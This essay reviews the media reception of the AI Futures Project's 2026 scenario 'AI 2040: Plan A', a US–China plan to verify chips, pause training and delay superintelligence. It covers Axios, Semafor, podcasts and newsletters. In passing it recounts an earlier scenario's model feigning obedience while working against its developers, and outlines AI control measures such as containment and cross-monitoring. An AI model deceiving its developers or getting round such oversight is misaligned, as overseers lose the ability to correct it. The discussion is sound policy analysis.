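# How AI 2040: Plan A Was Received in Summer 2026

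## What does AI 2040: Plan A propose?

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group in the United States, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal in the form of a story. The 90-page story, written by six authors and accompanied by more than a dozen supplements, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, it wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

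### The group and its earlier forecast

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a long guide from a Japanese consultancy, describes the contributors' roles. Thomas Larsen, who had earlier founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, started the project and had the final say on its content. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former governance researcher at OpenAI, supplied many of the central ideas and drafted much of the main text. Romeo Dean led the research on verification and the modelling of chips and the economy, Brendan Halstead modelled secret AI projects, and Eli Lifland managed the work and wrote several supplements. The sixth author, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote some passages but is not a listed author. His own post, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains much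 of how the plan would work, though he wrote it as personal opinion.

Most readers knew the group for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes a company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over the research that improves AI. In 2027 that research begins to run without people, and an intelligence explosion follows. Each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, and superintelligence appears within the year. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and a later model pretends to obey its developers while working against them. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for AI of this kind, though they have since added a note that their median estimates were somewhat later.

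Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed at predictive accuracy. Critics complained that it gave readers two scenarios and no practical path forward, an objection that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts among the strong ones in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026). In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, everyone dies. In the other, the people in charge make a hard reset at a crucial moment, which Mowshowitz likens to a hail mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. That ending showed that a good outcome was possible in theory, but nobody could have followed it as a plan.

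*AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's attempt at a plan, and it keeps the story form so that the plan can undergo what the group calls scenario scrutiny. This means testing a proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The group argues that most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer finds that success is less likely than it seemed or brings side effects the proposal's backers had not admitted. It therefore tested its own proposal first, and asked critics to compare the result with the best existing plans instead of with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices.

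### From 2027 to 2040

In the early chapters, the United States is not yet in control of events. In 2027 American firms rely on both human workers and AI agents, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget.

The scenario changes course in 2029, when the new president calls for an end to the "mad race toward superintelligence" and offers to work with other countries. The Chinese government agrees. In Hamamoto's account, Chinese leaders share the Americans' worries about lost jobs, social upheaval and a superintelligence that nobody controls, and also fear what the United States might do to China if it built superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

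The first year's measures are deliberately crude so that they are easy to check. Owners of large stocks of AI chips declare them, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power, or "compute".) Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Both countries also stop all new training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Existing models keep serving customers, a process called inference, while technicians fit the data centres with devices to verify that no training is taking place. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the arrangement, which is now called the Consortium.

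This first halt is short, and training resumes in January 2030. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) wrote that the argument does not depend on that date. If governments were plainly not confident that they could stop the theft of trained models, they could stay paused until they were. He conceded that the argument does depend somewhat on governments eventually being able to agree on whether such theft is possible.

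From 2030 to 2035, AI becomes steadily more capable under a common ceiling, which the two governments raise together and at the same rate. The same companies as before train the models in monitored data centres and sell access to them worldwide. In the scenario's economic model, real output grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. In 2035 AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium halts further capability gains. The scenario thus contains two halts with five years of rapid progress between them, which bears on the dispute among commentators over whether the plan is a "pause".

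Alexander gives two reasons for stopping at that level. The first is that such systems are similar enough to present ones that current methods of alignment (making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend) may more or less work on them. The second is that people can still contain the systems if those methods fail, an approach AI researchers call "control". Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centre, the network connection is so narrow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch every action and alert human monitors. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. The Consortium uses the time at this level to put very large numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, starting with how to make those AIs honest enough for people to rely on their research.

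In the scenario, this second halt lasts about five years, and a 2038 chapter is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science". But in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said that under the plan the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

In 2040 regulators gradually loosen the limits. People hand over more and more institutions and equipment to AIs, until humans could no longer shut everything down, and a careful move toward superintelligence begins. Alexander says the AIs receive final authority while humans still handle daily government. A president still makes policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them in a coup. He admits that superintelligence follows so soon afterwards "just for narrative flow". If the trusted AIs asked for time until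 2100, he would give it to them.

### How the parts of the deal support one another

The two governments never trust each other in this story, so the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. It therefore begins with chips, which are easier to monitor than software that anyone can copy across a border in seconds. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that satellites can see. The chips come from a handful of factories, and the most advanced factories need lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes.

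Alexander breaks the scheme into steps: taking joint control of the supply of new chips, finding the existing ones, and moving all of them into licensed data centres that both sides audit. He estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario, each side becomes confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. The monitoring devices are not yet finished, and Alexander expects them to take one to two years. The interview with Kokotajlo gives a cost estimate of single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and an extra 0.1 to 1 percent for each new data centre.

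The plan relies on total research transparency to show what engineers do with the chips, since knowing where the chips are does not reveal this. Companies publish how they design and train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private. Rival firms and outside auditors can then spot a dangerous practice, or a loyalty that someone has secretly trained into a model. Each country governs its own companies, with no world regulator, and everyone can see the results. If one country dislikes what a company in another is doing, the governments talk and perhaps agree to ban it.

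Under Plan A, companies do not publish their trained models' weights, the numbers that make a finished model run. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes the authors' reasons. The first is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and terrorists might use it to design biological weapons. The second is that a secret project could use open weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and on the scenario's default path AI goes from beating the top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

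Publishing AI research also helps cheats and latecomers. AI 2040: Plan A welcomes the help to latecomers because, with open research and a ceiling on progress, it expects dozens of companies in many countries to reach the frontier, so that no single firm or government controls the only advanced AI. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this diffusion follows from slowness and openness without needing much additional policy. Some readers instead wanted AI research kept secret in the way nuclear weapons research is. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech among researchers would probably harm the public's ability to judge AI risks and safety claims, though it was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared.

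To guard against cheats, the Consortium steers progress towards bigger computers rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. This creates what researchers call a compute overhang, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more hardware than before. The scenario's figures imply roughly 280 million H100-equivalents worldwide around the time of the deal, and the total reaches 60 billion by 2034, about two hundred times as many. Larsen's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would run about six times slower, so the extra chips would speed one up considerably.

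*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes mutually assured compute destruction in case the deal between the United States and China breaks down. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each would find it hardest to defend them against the other. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before the Americans could capture them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Kill switches held by the rival could also serve this purpose. Both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, without anyone needing to bomb a city. In a supplement that *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes, Larsen concludes that building the data centres makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and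 the destruction would really take place.

### What the authors recommend and what they predict

AI 2040: Plan A describes itself on its front page as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments adopt the deal but does not expect them to. Its account of what happens after adoption, from the economic boom to the state of alignment research, is a forecast. Critics who say that Washington would never do this therefore agree with Plan A about the odds, but those who say that the economy could not grow so fast dispute its forecast.

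Adopting the plan requires China's consent, but AI 2040: Plan A does not simply assume it. According to Alexander, the scenario stipulates that the United States acts wisely, while every other country has to behave as it plausibly would, including trying to thwart America when that serves its interests.

Five of the six authors estimated the chance that Plan A will happen, and their answers range from 3 to 15 percent. The figure in the interview with Kokotajlo is 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan.

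### Plans B, C, D and S

In the 2029 chapter the president could also have chosen otherwise, and the authors sketch four alternatives.

Under Plan D, "Race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), companies continue at nearly full speed and devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety. Under Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the leading laboratory uses part of its head start over its rivals for safety work. Plan B, "Fight China", lengthens that head start through sabotage. The president merges the main American laboratories' work into one project, attacks China's programme with cyber operations or physical force, and uses the time gained for safety. Plan S, "Shut it all down", halts all frontier progress for at least a few years, and its variants set different conditions for resuming work.

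Lifland estimated how every plan except Plan S would turn out if a government started attempting it in early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces these estimates, along with the authors' odds that each plan happens. "Takeoff" here means the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over the world. Plan C+ is Plan C with domestic regulation.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
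|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland calls himself "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, which are one forecaster's judgement. He is confident only in the ranking, which puts Plan A well ahead of B, C and D.

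Plan S, a total halt, is the serious alternative to Plan A. AI 2040: Plan A argues against it mainly on the grounds that treaties don't last. The START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after about thirty years. If a total halt ended the same way, the race would resume, perhaps under worse conditions than today's, and the world would have gained little from the delay. A halt would also give anyone with hidden chips more time, and a dangerous model would need less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improved. Plan A would instead use the years of cooperation to build expert-level AI under supervision and have it work on alignment.

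In a reply beneath Mowshowitz's post, the team's own modelling puts the chance of a secret project reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly decays by then closer to 50 percent. This much larger danger threatens Plan A too, because the scenario's ending depends on the deal surviving until 2040.

AI 2040: Plan A presents its preference for Plan A over Plan S as tentative. It says the case for Plan S is stronger to the extent that the deal looks stable and that more capable AI in the deal's early years would add little to safety, or would add more danger than help. Its preferred versions of Plan S are temporary: stop first, spend several years planning, then resume. When a reader on the forum LessWrong pressed for a complete ban, the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better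 than Plan A".

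## How did news outlets report the plan?

On launch day the AI Futures Project warned that summaries would not do the scenario justice, because it had written the scenario to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. Axios and Semafor, two American news sites, each summarised it within a day in about 400 words.

### Axios, 9 July

The group shared the text with Axios before releasing it. Axios' *First look* is a news story in short bulleted paragraphs, based on interviews with Kokotajlo and Larsen. Kokotajlo said a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. Larsen called the present course a "really scary status quo" and wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

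The AI Futures Project summarizes the whole plan in one sentence on the scenario's front page. Of the measures in that sentence, Axios reported the delay, the open research and the spread of AI to more companies and countries, but not mutually assured compute destruction.

Axios also said little about enforcement in general. It reported that the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", but did not explain how either country would check on the other. The most concrete measure in the article is transparency. Kokotajlo said companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework". Without the rest of the plan, the proposal looks like a general call for caution and openness, which is easier both to agree with and to dismiss as vague. Axios called the work an essay, a proposal and a report, but did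 not mention that it is written as a story.

According to Axios, the researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Their position is less fatalistic, since they take Plan S, a total halt, seriously.

Axios quoted no official, AI company or outside researcher. It raised doubts itself in a closing passage that cited a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that "just came around to the idea of AI safety". Kokotajlo answered that it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen. Axios did not report the low odds of adoption that the authors themselves gave, which would have helped readers judge how literally he meant this.

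### Semafor, 10 July

The next day Semafor published an opinion column by Reed Albergotti under the heading "Reed's view". Albergotti, who had also interviewed Kokotajlo, was mostly interested in economic growth.

Albergotti called the plan "far from anti-AI propaganda". He wrote that it allows AI to accelerate enough to create unprecedented growth, and that it rejects the idea that replacing human labour will ruin the economy. Kokotajlo encouraged this reading, saying "We're not exactly de-growthers" and that anyone who wants the abundance has to avoid the risks that come with it.

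The two articles could seem to disagree about jobs. Axios listed mass job loss among the dangers that a slower timeline would reduce, along with losing control of AI and governments running out of time to make policy. Albergotti described the plan as taking a relaxed approach to automation. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can lose their jobs in a fast-growing economy, but neither article included enough of the economics for a reader to see this.

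Albergotti also argued that existing models would drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided companies built the data centres and other infrastructure to run them. If he is right, a halt would do less economic harm than its opponents fear. But his argument supports Plan S at least as well as Plan A. The boom in Plan A depends on AI that keeps improving, so that boom is not evidence of what today's models could do.

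Albergotti's main complaint was political. He wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because world leaders suddenly come together and set aside politics, personal interest and greed. He thought brave leadership was scarcer than "GPUs and high-bandwidth memory", the processors and memory chips that AI data centres need. AI 2040: Plan A also says that adoption is unlikely, but it does not rely on selfless leaders. In its scenario, China signs out of self-interest, which Albergotti left out. His only description of the safeguards against cheating was "pretty far-out". Below the column, Semafor listed a related CNBC report that China's top diplomat had said in June that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation.

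Albergotti then wrote that the AI safety movement had so far used fear as a motivator, most clearly in *AI 2027*, and asked whether a hopeful message about prosperity would be a better sales pitch or lead to better outcomes. Kokotajlo replied that the group had set out to analyse the problem carefully, not to win people over. He expected its "clumsy framing" to annoy many readers, but hoped that "more savvy people" would build on the scenario and write a plan that was "really compelling and inspiring".

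That answer leaves the question open, because the group had already tried more than one framing. It calls Plan A a "positive vision" of how humanity could reach a flourishing future on the front page, but its launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Albergotti's reaction is some evidence about which framing works. He had disliked the gloom of the earlier report, and the growth in Plan A won him over, but he still did not believe in the diplomacy. More optimism would not have changed that, though a fuller account of why each government would sign might have.

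He also reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were already criticising the idea, though he named none of them.

### Podcasts and newsletters

Podcasts whose listeners already follow AI policy covered the plan at greater length. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, interviewed Kokotajlo on its *Scaling Laws* podcast. Kevin Frazier, who hosts the podcast and directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, asked him to explain scenario scrutiny and respond to feedback from Tom Davidson, an AI policy researcher. Frazier also asked why Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

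Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo on 27 and 28 July for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce the interview as covering what it would take to enact the plan, how the United States and China could reach an agreement, and which alternatives are likeliest, "both good and disastrous". Axios and Semafor had said little about the alternatives.

The two podcasts added a great deal of detail, but it came from Kokotajlo, who was also a source for the Axios story and the Semafor column. Listeners therefore heard objections as questions from a host, which the plan's best-known advocate then answered.

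Newsletters were more opinionated. The harshest was Faster, Please!, a Substack by the economic policy writer James Pethokoukis, who called *AI 2040* the "buzzy continuation" of *AI 2027*. He adapted a legal maxim about witnesses, "false in one thing, false in everything", to argue that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd, which was roughly how he saw *AI 2040*.

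Pethokoukis's maxim makes more sense for witnesses than for policy proposals, because a jury has to take the rest of a witness's testimony on the same person's word. A reader can reject the plan's growth forecast and still want governments to count chips, or think a treaty with China impossible and still want companies to publish their safety research. The maxim is a stronger objection to the plan's story, since each chapter depends on the ones before it.

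Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* was friendlier. Its item "A Plan to Tame AI" described the scenario as a highly ambitious road map and said the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had "held up pretty well". It cited *AI 2027*'s predictions of the dramatic rise of AI coding agents in early 2026 and of a national security panic that, "if you squint", resembled that summer's alarm over Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Scott Alexander made almost the same case in *Introducing Plan A*, citing coding agents and a political fight over Fable, another Anthropic model.

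A good forecasting record is a reason to read the group's next work, but it supports some parts of Plan A better than others. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI systems to take longer than he had first predicted to code autonomously and so speed up their own development. Agents had therefore arrived about when *AI 2027* predicted, but the step that sets off its intelligence explosion was running late. Success at predicting products is also weak evidence that someone can design a treaty, which Plan A requires.

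*AISN #77*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, covered Plan A alongside new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta, an open letter about economic disruption, and the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI had launched one of those models, GPT-5.6, to the public on 9 July, the same day the AI Futures Project published its scenario, so technology reporters had a major product launch to cover as well as a 90-page policy proposal. Alexander said the release of Plan A had first slipped and then moved forward, and he called its arrival in the week after America's 250th birthday "a total coincidence".

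SmarterX, an American company, summarized the plan for business readers in a three-minute blog post, *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, which made clear that the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction. But Paul Roetzer, the expert it cited, thought the near-term setup was the part Americans must not ignore. Those early chapters, set before any deal, are the part most like *AI 2027*.

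### Coverage outside the United States

Within a week or so, a Czech Substack newsletter had introduced the scenario. The newsletter called *AI 2027* an excellent study and said that, unfortunately, many of its estimates had already come true. It explained that the group still considered the course in *AI 2027* the most likely one, but was now trying to show in detail how things could go better. Few of the short English pieces explained the relation between the two scenarios as clearly.

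Hamamoto's guide for the Japanese consultancy followed on 25 July, and he was still updating it at the end of October. He wrote for companies considering how to use AI, but he covered all five plans and the authors' odds for them, which Axios and Semafor had left out.

A more critical account appeared in Russian in the autumn. Eclibra's *90 страниц против одной реплики* ("90 pages against one remark"), published on 1 October 2026, centres on a single objection that Eclibra attributes to an economist and considers fatal. Under the plan, software stands still while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster once it began. Eclibra puts the growth in chips at about a hundredfold by 2033 and says that every tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster, which implies an explosion roughly 25 times faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges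 this problem, known as the compute overhang, and Larsen's estimate of the effect of a tenfold increase is slightly higher than Eclibra's. Neither Axios nor Semafor had mentioned the problem.

### How the coverage compares with that of AI 2027

The group's first scenario had reached a general audience in 2025 through the *New York Times*. About six weeks after its release, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo at length on his *Times* podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The newspaper's headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat began by asking how fast the AI revolution was really happening and when Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational.

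*AI 2027* also stayed in the news. The AI Futures Project received enough responses that year to publish a roundup called "AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism", and a newspaper covered Kokotajlo's revised dates nine months after the release. Forecasts attract this kind of attention because reporters can check their dates and write about them again whenever the forecaster changes his mind. Editors have fewer reasons to return to a recommendation that its own authors expect governments to reject.

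Much of the interest in Plan A came from the reputation of *AI 2027*. Axios, Semafor, Aventine, Pethokoukis and the Czech newsletter all introduced the plan as the work of the people behind that earlier scenario, but they described the scenario differently. Albergotti reduced it to "Humanity doesn't make it", which is the ending its authors expected but not the only one they wrote. Pethokoukis and the Czech newsletter gave both endings, extinction and the concentration of power in a few hands. Plan A proposes spreading advanced AI across dozens of companies to address the danger of concentrated power, so a reader who has heard only about extinction may wonder what that proposal is for.

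Outlets also varied in how firmly they linked *AI 2027* to JD Vance, the US vice-president. Axios stated that he had read it. The Irish Examiner had reported more cautiously that he "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. Both accounts suggest that *AI 2027* had drawn attention near the top of the US government, which would have to negotiate the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

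Critics compared both scenarios to fiction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction" in criticizing its account of what AI would do, while Albergotti used "fairy tale" to criticize how *AI 2040* expected politicians to act. Interviewers' questions to Kokotajlo also shifted from AI to politics. Douthat had asked how soon superintelligence would come and whether it would destroy its makers, while Frazier and Rodriguez focused on whether governments would adopt a plan to delay it and how they could make it work.

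## Did the summaries get the pause right?

Writers who gave the plan only a line or two usually said it would slow AI down, pause it, or delay superintelligence until 2040. All of this happens in the scenario, but at different times. Training stops briefly in 2029 and resumes under a shared ceiling, and in 2035 the Consortium halts further gains in capability. A short summary can describe one of these stages correctly and still give the wrong idea of the others.

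"AI 2040: Plan A" gave summarisers little help with the pause. The AI Futures Project's one-sentence version on the front page says that humanity "delays the development of superintelligence until 2040", but leaves out both halts.

### Slow, pause or delay

Axios opened its story with the advice to "slow everything down". In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz called this "not technically wrong" but said that such a short version invited an obvious misinterpretation.

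The word "everything" is too broad. Plan A slows progress from AI that can automate coding to superintelligence, but it restrains the economy only very loosely. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries would use tradable limits on compute to cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the slowdown would feel "faster than any period in human history". Someone who read only the first sentence of the Axios article might picture a general freeze. Axios partly corrected that impression further down by quoting the authors' phrase about companies "scaling slowly and safely", which shows that companies would go on building more capable AI.

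Semafor's wording is harder to match to the plan. Albergotti wrote that the group wanted "a temporary pause of frontier AI research" so that the industry could build "some scaffolding around safe development", and later that the plan "pauses development for a couple of years". The purpose he gave fits the 2029 halt, when technicians install the monitoring devices. But "a couple of years" fits neither halt, since the 2029 halt ends within about a year and the 2035 halt lasts about five.

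Read charitably, Albergotti described the first halt fairly well and left out the second. The first halt is shorter in the story, but a couple of years is a reasonable guess at how long it would last in practice, because the monitoring devices may take up to two years to finish and Larsen allows for a longer first halt.

But the second halt matters more. It keeps AI below superintelligence while the alignment work is done. "Pause of frontier AI research" would be a poor name for it, because enormous numbers of expert-level AIs do alignment research during those years. Albergotti also never wrote that the plan would delay superintelligence, and his column mentions 2040 only in the scenario's title. His readers could easily have thought that the group wanted a two-year break before development resumed as normal, which is a much milder proposal than the real one.

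Headlines about a delay were more accurate. SmarterX called the scenario a plan "to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040", and Lawfare described it as a policy pathway to "delaying superintelligence". Both wordings are close to the authors' own and specify that the plan delays superintelligence, unlike "slow everything down" and "temporary pause".

Even so, a headline with "until 2040" in it makes the year sound like a term of the treaty, when it is only the year in which the story's alignment research happens to succeed. Kokotajlo would extend the halt indefinitely if the research did not succeed. A subheading in *AI Futures Project releases 2040 scenario delaying superintelligence*, by the news aggregator NeuronFeed, goes further and refers to "the 10-year delay", which is the gap between 2040 and 2030, the scenario's date for superintelligence without a deal.

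That subtraction is correct for the story, but the AI Futures Project is much less sure about the real world. It explains on the front page that it picked a timeline because a concrete scenario needs one. It expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2036, so a delay to 2040 could last anywhere from four to thirteen years. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, a few weeks before the scenario's new president would take office. If he is right, governments would have to start earlier than they do in the story. The group says it wants something like Plan A soon, which a headline about 2040 can obscure.

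Longer and friendlier accounts also left out a halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the stop to all new training runs, the restart and the eventual handover to aligned AIs, but not the halt of 2035. Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, left the earlier stop out of his account of the plan's pacing. He described a push to train more AI in the early 2030s and a pause in the middle of the decade. He also gave the expert-level AIs "the next ~10 years" to solve alignment, which is hard to reconcile with a handover around 2040.

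### "Buy time"

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, and Larsen had the most direct argument over the wording. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* and notes that the economist Tyler Cowen had reposted Tabarrok's comment.

Tabarrok asked whether the best plan was still "pause and let us figure out what to do". He thought events had destroyed whatever credibility that policy once had, and asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if the world had paused AI in 2023. He also argued that companies have commercial reasons to work on alignment. Larsen replied that this was not the plan, and asked whether Tabarrok had read the scenario. He wrote that AI 2040: Plan A recommends "scaling quickly" to AI as capable as top human experts, and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation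 was nevertheless "Buy Time", and that its main feature was more time to organise research that might "perhaps someday" solve the problem.

Larsen gave the better description of the timetable. Tabarrok's question about 2023 is a good argument against stopping while AI is weak, but AI 2040 makes a similar argument. It prefers Plan A to a total halt partly because more capable systems, under supervision, could do much of the safety research. A pause in 2023 would have left people to do that research without such help. The question is therefore a much stronger objection to Plan S than to Plan A.

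Tabarrok was right, though, that the pause is meant to buy time. When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo later that month for the plan's founding principles, Kokotajlo began his answer with "principle one, buy time". Mowshowitz complained that the authors "don't phrase it like that", which is fair if he meant "perhaps someday" but not if he meant "Buy Time". Tabarrok was also right that nobody yet has the solution that the extra time would be used to find. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that even a decade probably would not be enough if only humans were doing the research.

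Larsen's reply also left out the halt of 2029, which comes well before AI reaches the level of top experts. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader pointed out that Plan A "starts with a temporary full shutdown". Investors would not know when it would end or what pace governments would allow afterwards, so this reader expected a huge fall in share prices, 30 to 50 percent as large as the fall if governments dismantled the entire chip supply chain. Another reader replied that investors would also see a good chance of training resuming soon. Whichever reader is right about share prices, investors in AI companies would consider this first halt a pause.

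The level at which the second halt begins is also less settled than Larsen made it sound. In the same discussion, a sceptic doubted that humans could keep control of millions of human-level AIs for years. The authors' side replied that if control stopped working before AI reached the level of top experts, the world would have to "pause at a lower level of capability". If alignment took longer than expected, the story would stretch over more years. A fair one-line version of Plan A might be that the world stops briefly to set up inspections, continues as long as it can contain what it builds, and then stops again until alignment is solid. That is longer than either Tabarrok's version or Larsen's, and no outlet printed anything like it.

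### Which points survived

Mowshowitz expected that most people who reacted to Plan A would not read it and would condense it into a few sentences. He listed the five points he thought they would mostly discuss, starting with the one he expected to get the most attention. This was only partly a forecast, because he had already seen the Axios story and quoted it in the same passage. The two news pieces from the first two days compare with his list as follows.

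| Mowshowitz's point | Axios | Semafor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI development | Yes | Yes, as a pause |
| Make a deal with China to do it | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the world's major stocks of compute | No, only a "verified slowdown" | No, only "pretty far-out ways" to stop cheating |
| Use mutually assured compute destruction | No | Not by name |
| Things still move very fast, with superintelligence by 2040 and vast growth before it | The date, but not the growth | The growth, but not the date |

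Mowshowitz was right about the top of the list. Neither article explained the points about compute, which make the deal enforceable, well enough for readers to explain them to someone else. People who argued about the plan online engaged with these points more. Tom Davidson worried about the chips that would pile up during the slowdown, and Kyle Corbitt, another commenter Mowshowitz quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. These arguments count in Mowshowitz's favour because he was predicting what people would discuss.

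Axios and Semafor each reported only part of the fifth point. Axios said the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 but left out the economic boom in the meantime, so the plan could look like stagnation to its readers. Semafor mentioned only the boom.

Mowshowitz's five points leave out research transparency and the spread of advanced AI to many companies and countries, although Axios had reported both and Mowshowitz himself calls transparency "a key focus of Plan A". These are two of the four principles that Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez, and Plan A relies on them to keep power from collecting in a few hands. Someone who knew only the five points would know that two governments take control of the world's chips, but not about the measures that are supposed to make this tolerable.

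### Aims, forecasts and dates

Some of the confusion came from the scenario's form. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, helped criticise and improve the plan while the group was writing it. After publication he wrote a critique of its framing called "Selective Optimism". According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Ngo sees Plan A as an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard for readers to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz added that many people had struggled with this.

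The AI Futures Project's front page says that adopting the deal is a recommendation and that what follows from it is a forecast. This rule works well for the economy but badly for 2035 to 2040, the years a summary of the pause has to get right. The authors recommend stopping at the level of top experts, and they forecast that AI will get there in 2035 and that alignment research will then take about five years. But the scenario moves quickly to superintelligence after the handover because, as Alexander admitted, the story needed to keep going. Mowshowitz says that both Ngo and the authors would prefer a slower handover than the scenario describes. A reader who followed the front page's rule would have concluded that the authors wanted, or at least expected, the fast one.

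Alexander's post blurs the line between what the group wants and what it predicts. He calls the whole scenario "a wish list" and its middle chapters, in which expert-level AIs solve one social problem after another, the group's "pleasant fantasy". According to the front page, however, those chapters are predictions. The authors had also accused their critics of preferring something very close to a pleasant fantasy.

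Larsen replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. That answers the question for anyone who looks it up, but it does little to help the much larger number of people who will read only the main story or an article about it. By pointing to the supplement, Larsen also concedes that the story alone does not make the distinction clear. The question came up again in the interview with Rodriguez, where the segment on which parts are recommendations and which are predictions starts nearly three and a half hours in.

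Mowshowitz did not think there was a good solution. He argued that a story has to follow one path out of many and mix hope, realism and some individually unlikely events. He considered the alternative, to stop writing scenarios, far worse. He does not mention an easier remedy, which is to put the supplement's labels into the story itself, beside the events they describe.

Ngo also recommended taking out all the dates, because he thought the details were the valuable part and people would fixate on the year 2040 instead. Mowshowitz had heard the same complaint about *AI 2027* and rejected it both times. If the dates had been left out, he wrote, critics would first have said that a plan without dates was useless, and they would have been right. He argued that people who stop at a headline were never going to study the details, and that a striking date might draw a few of them in.

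As Ngo predicted, writers seized on 2040, which appears in most of the short headlines. But the coverage doesn't support his advice, because the summaries that used the date were more accurate than the ones that did not. "Delay superintelligence until 2040" gives readers the goal and a rough idea of the scale. "Temporary pause" and "pause and let us figure out what to do" give neither, and both led people to imagine a different plan. The date's main drawback is that it looks like a fixed term. Plan A could have reduced this problem by stating the conditions for ending each halt as prominently as the years, since Larsen and Kokotajlo quickly named those conditions when asked.

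### Policy written as fiction

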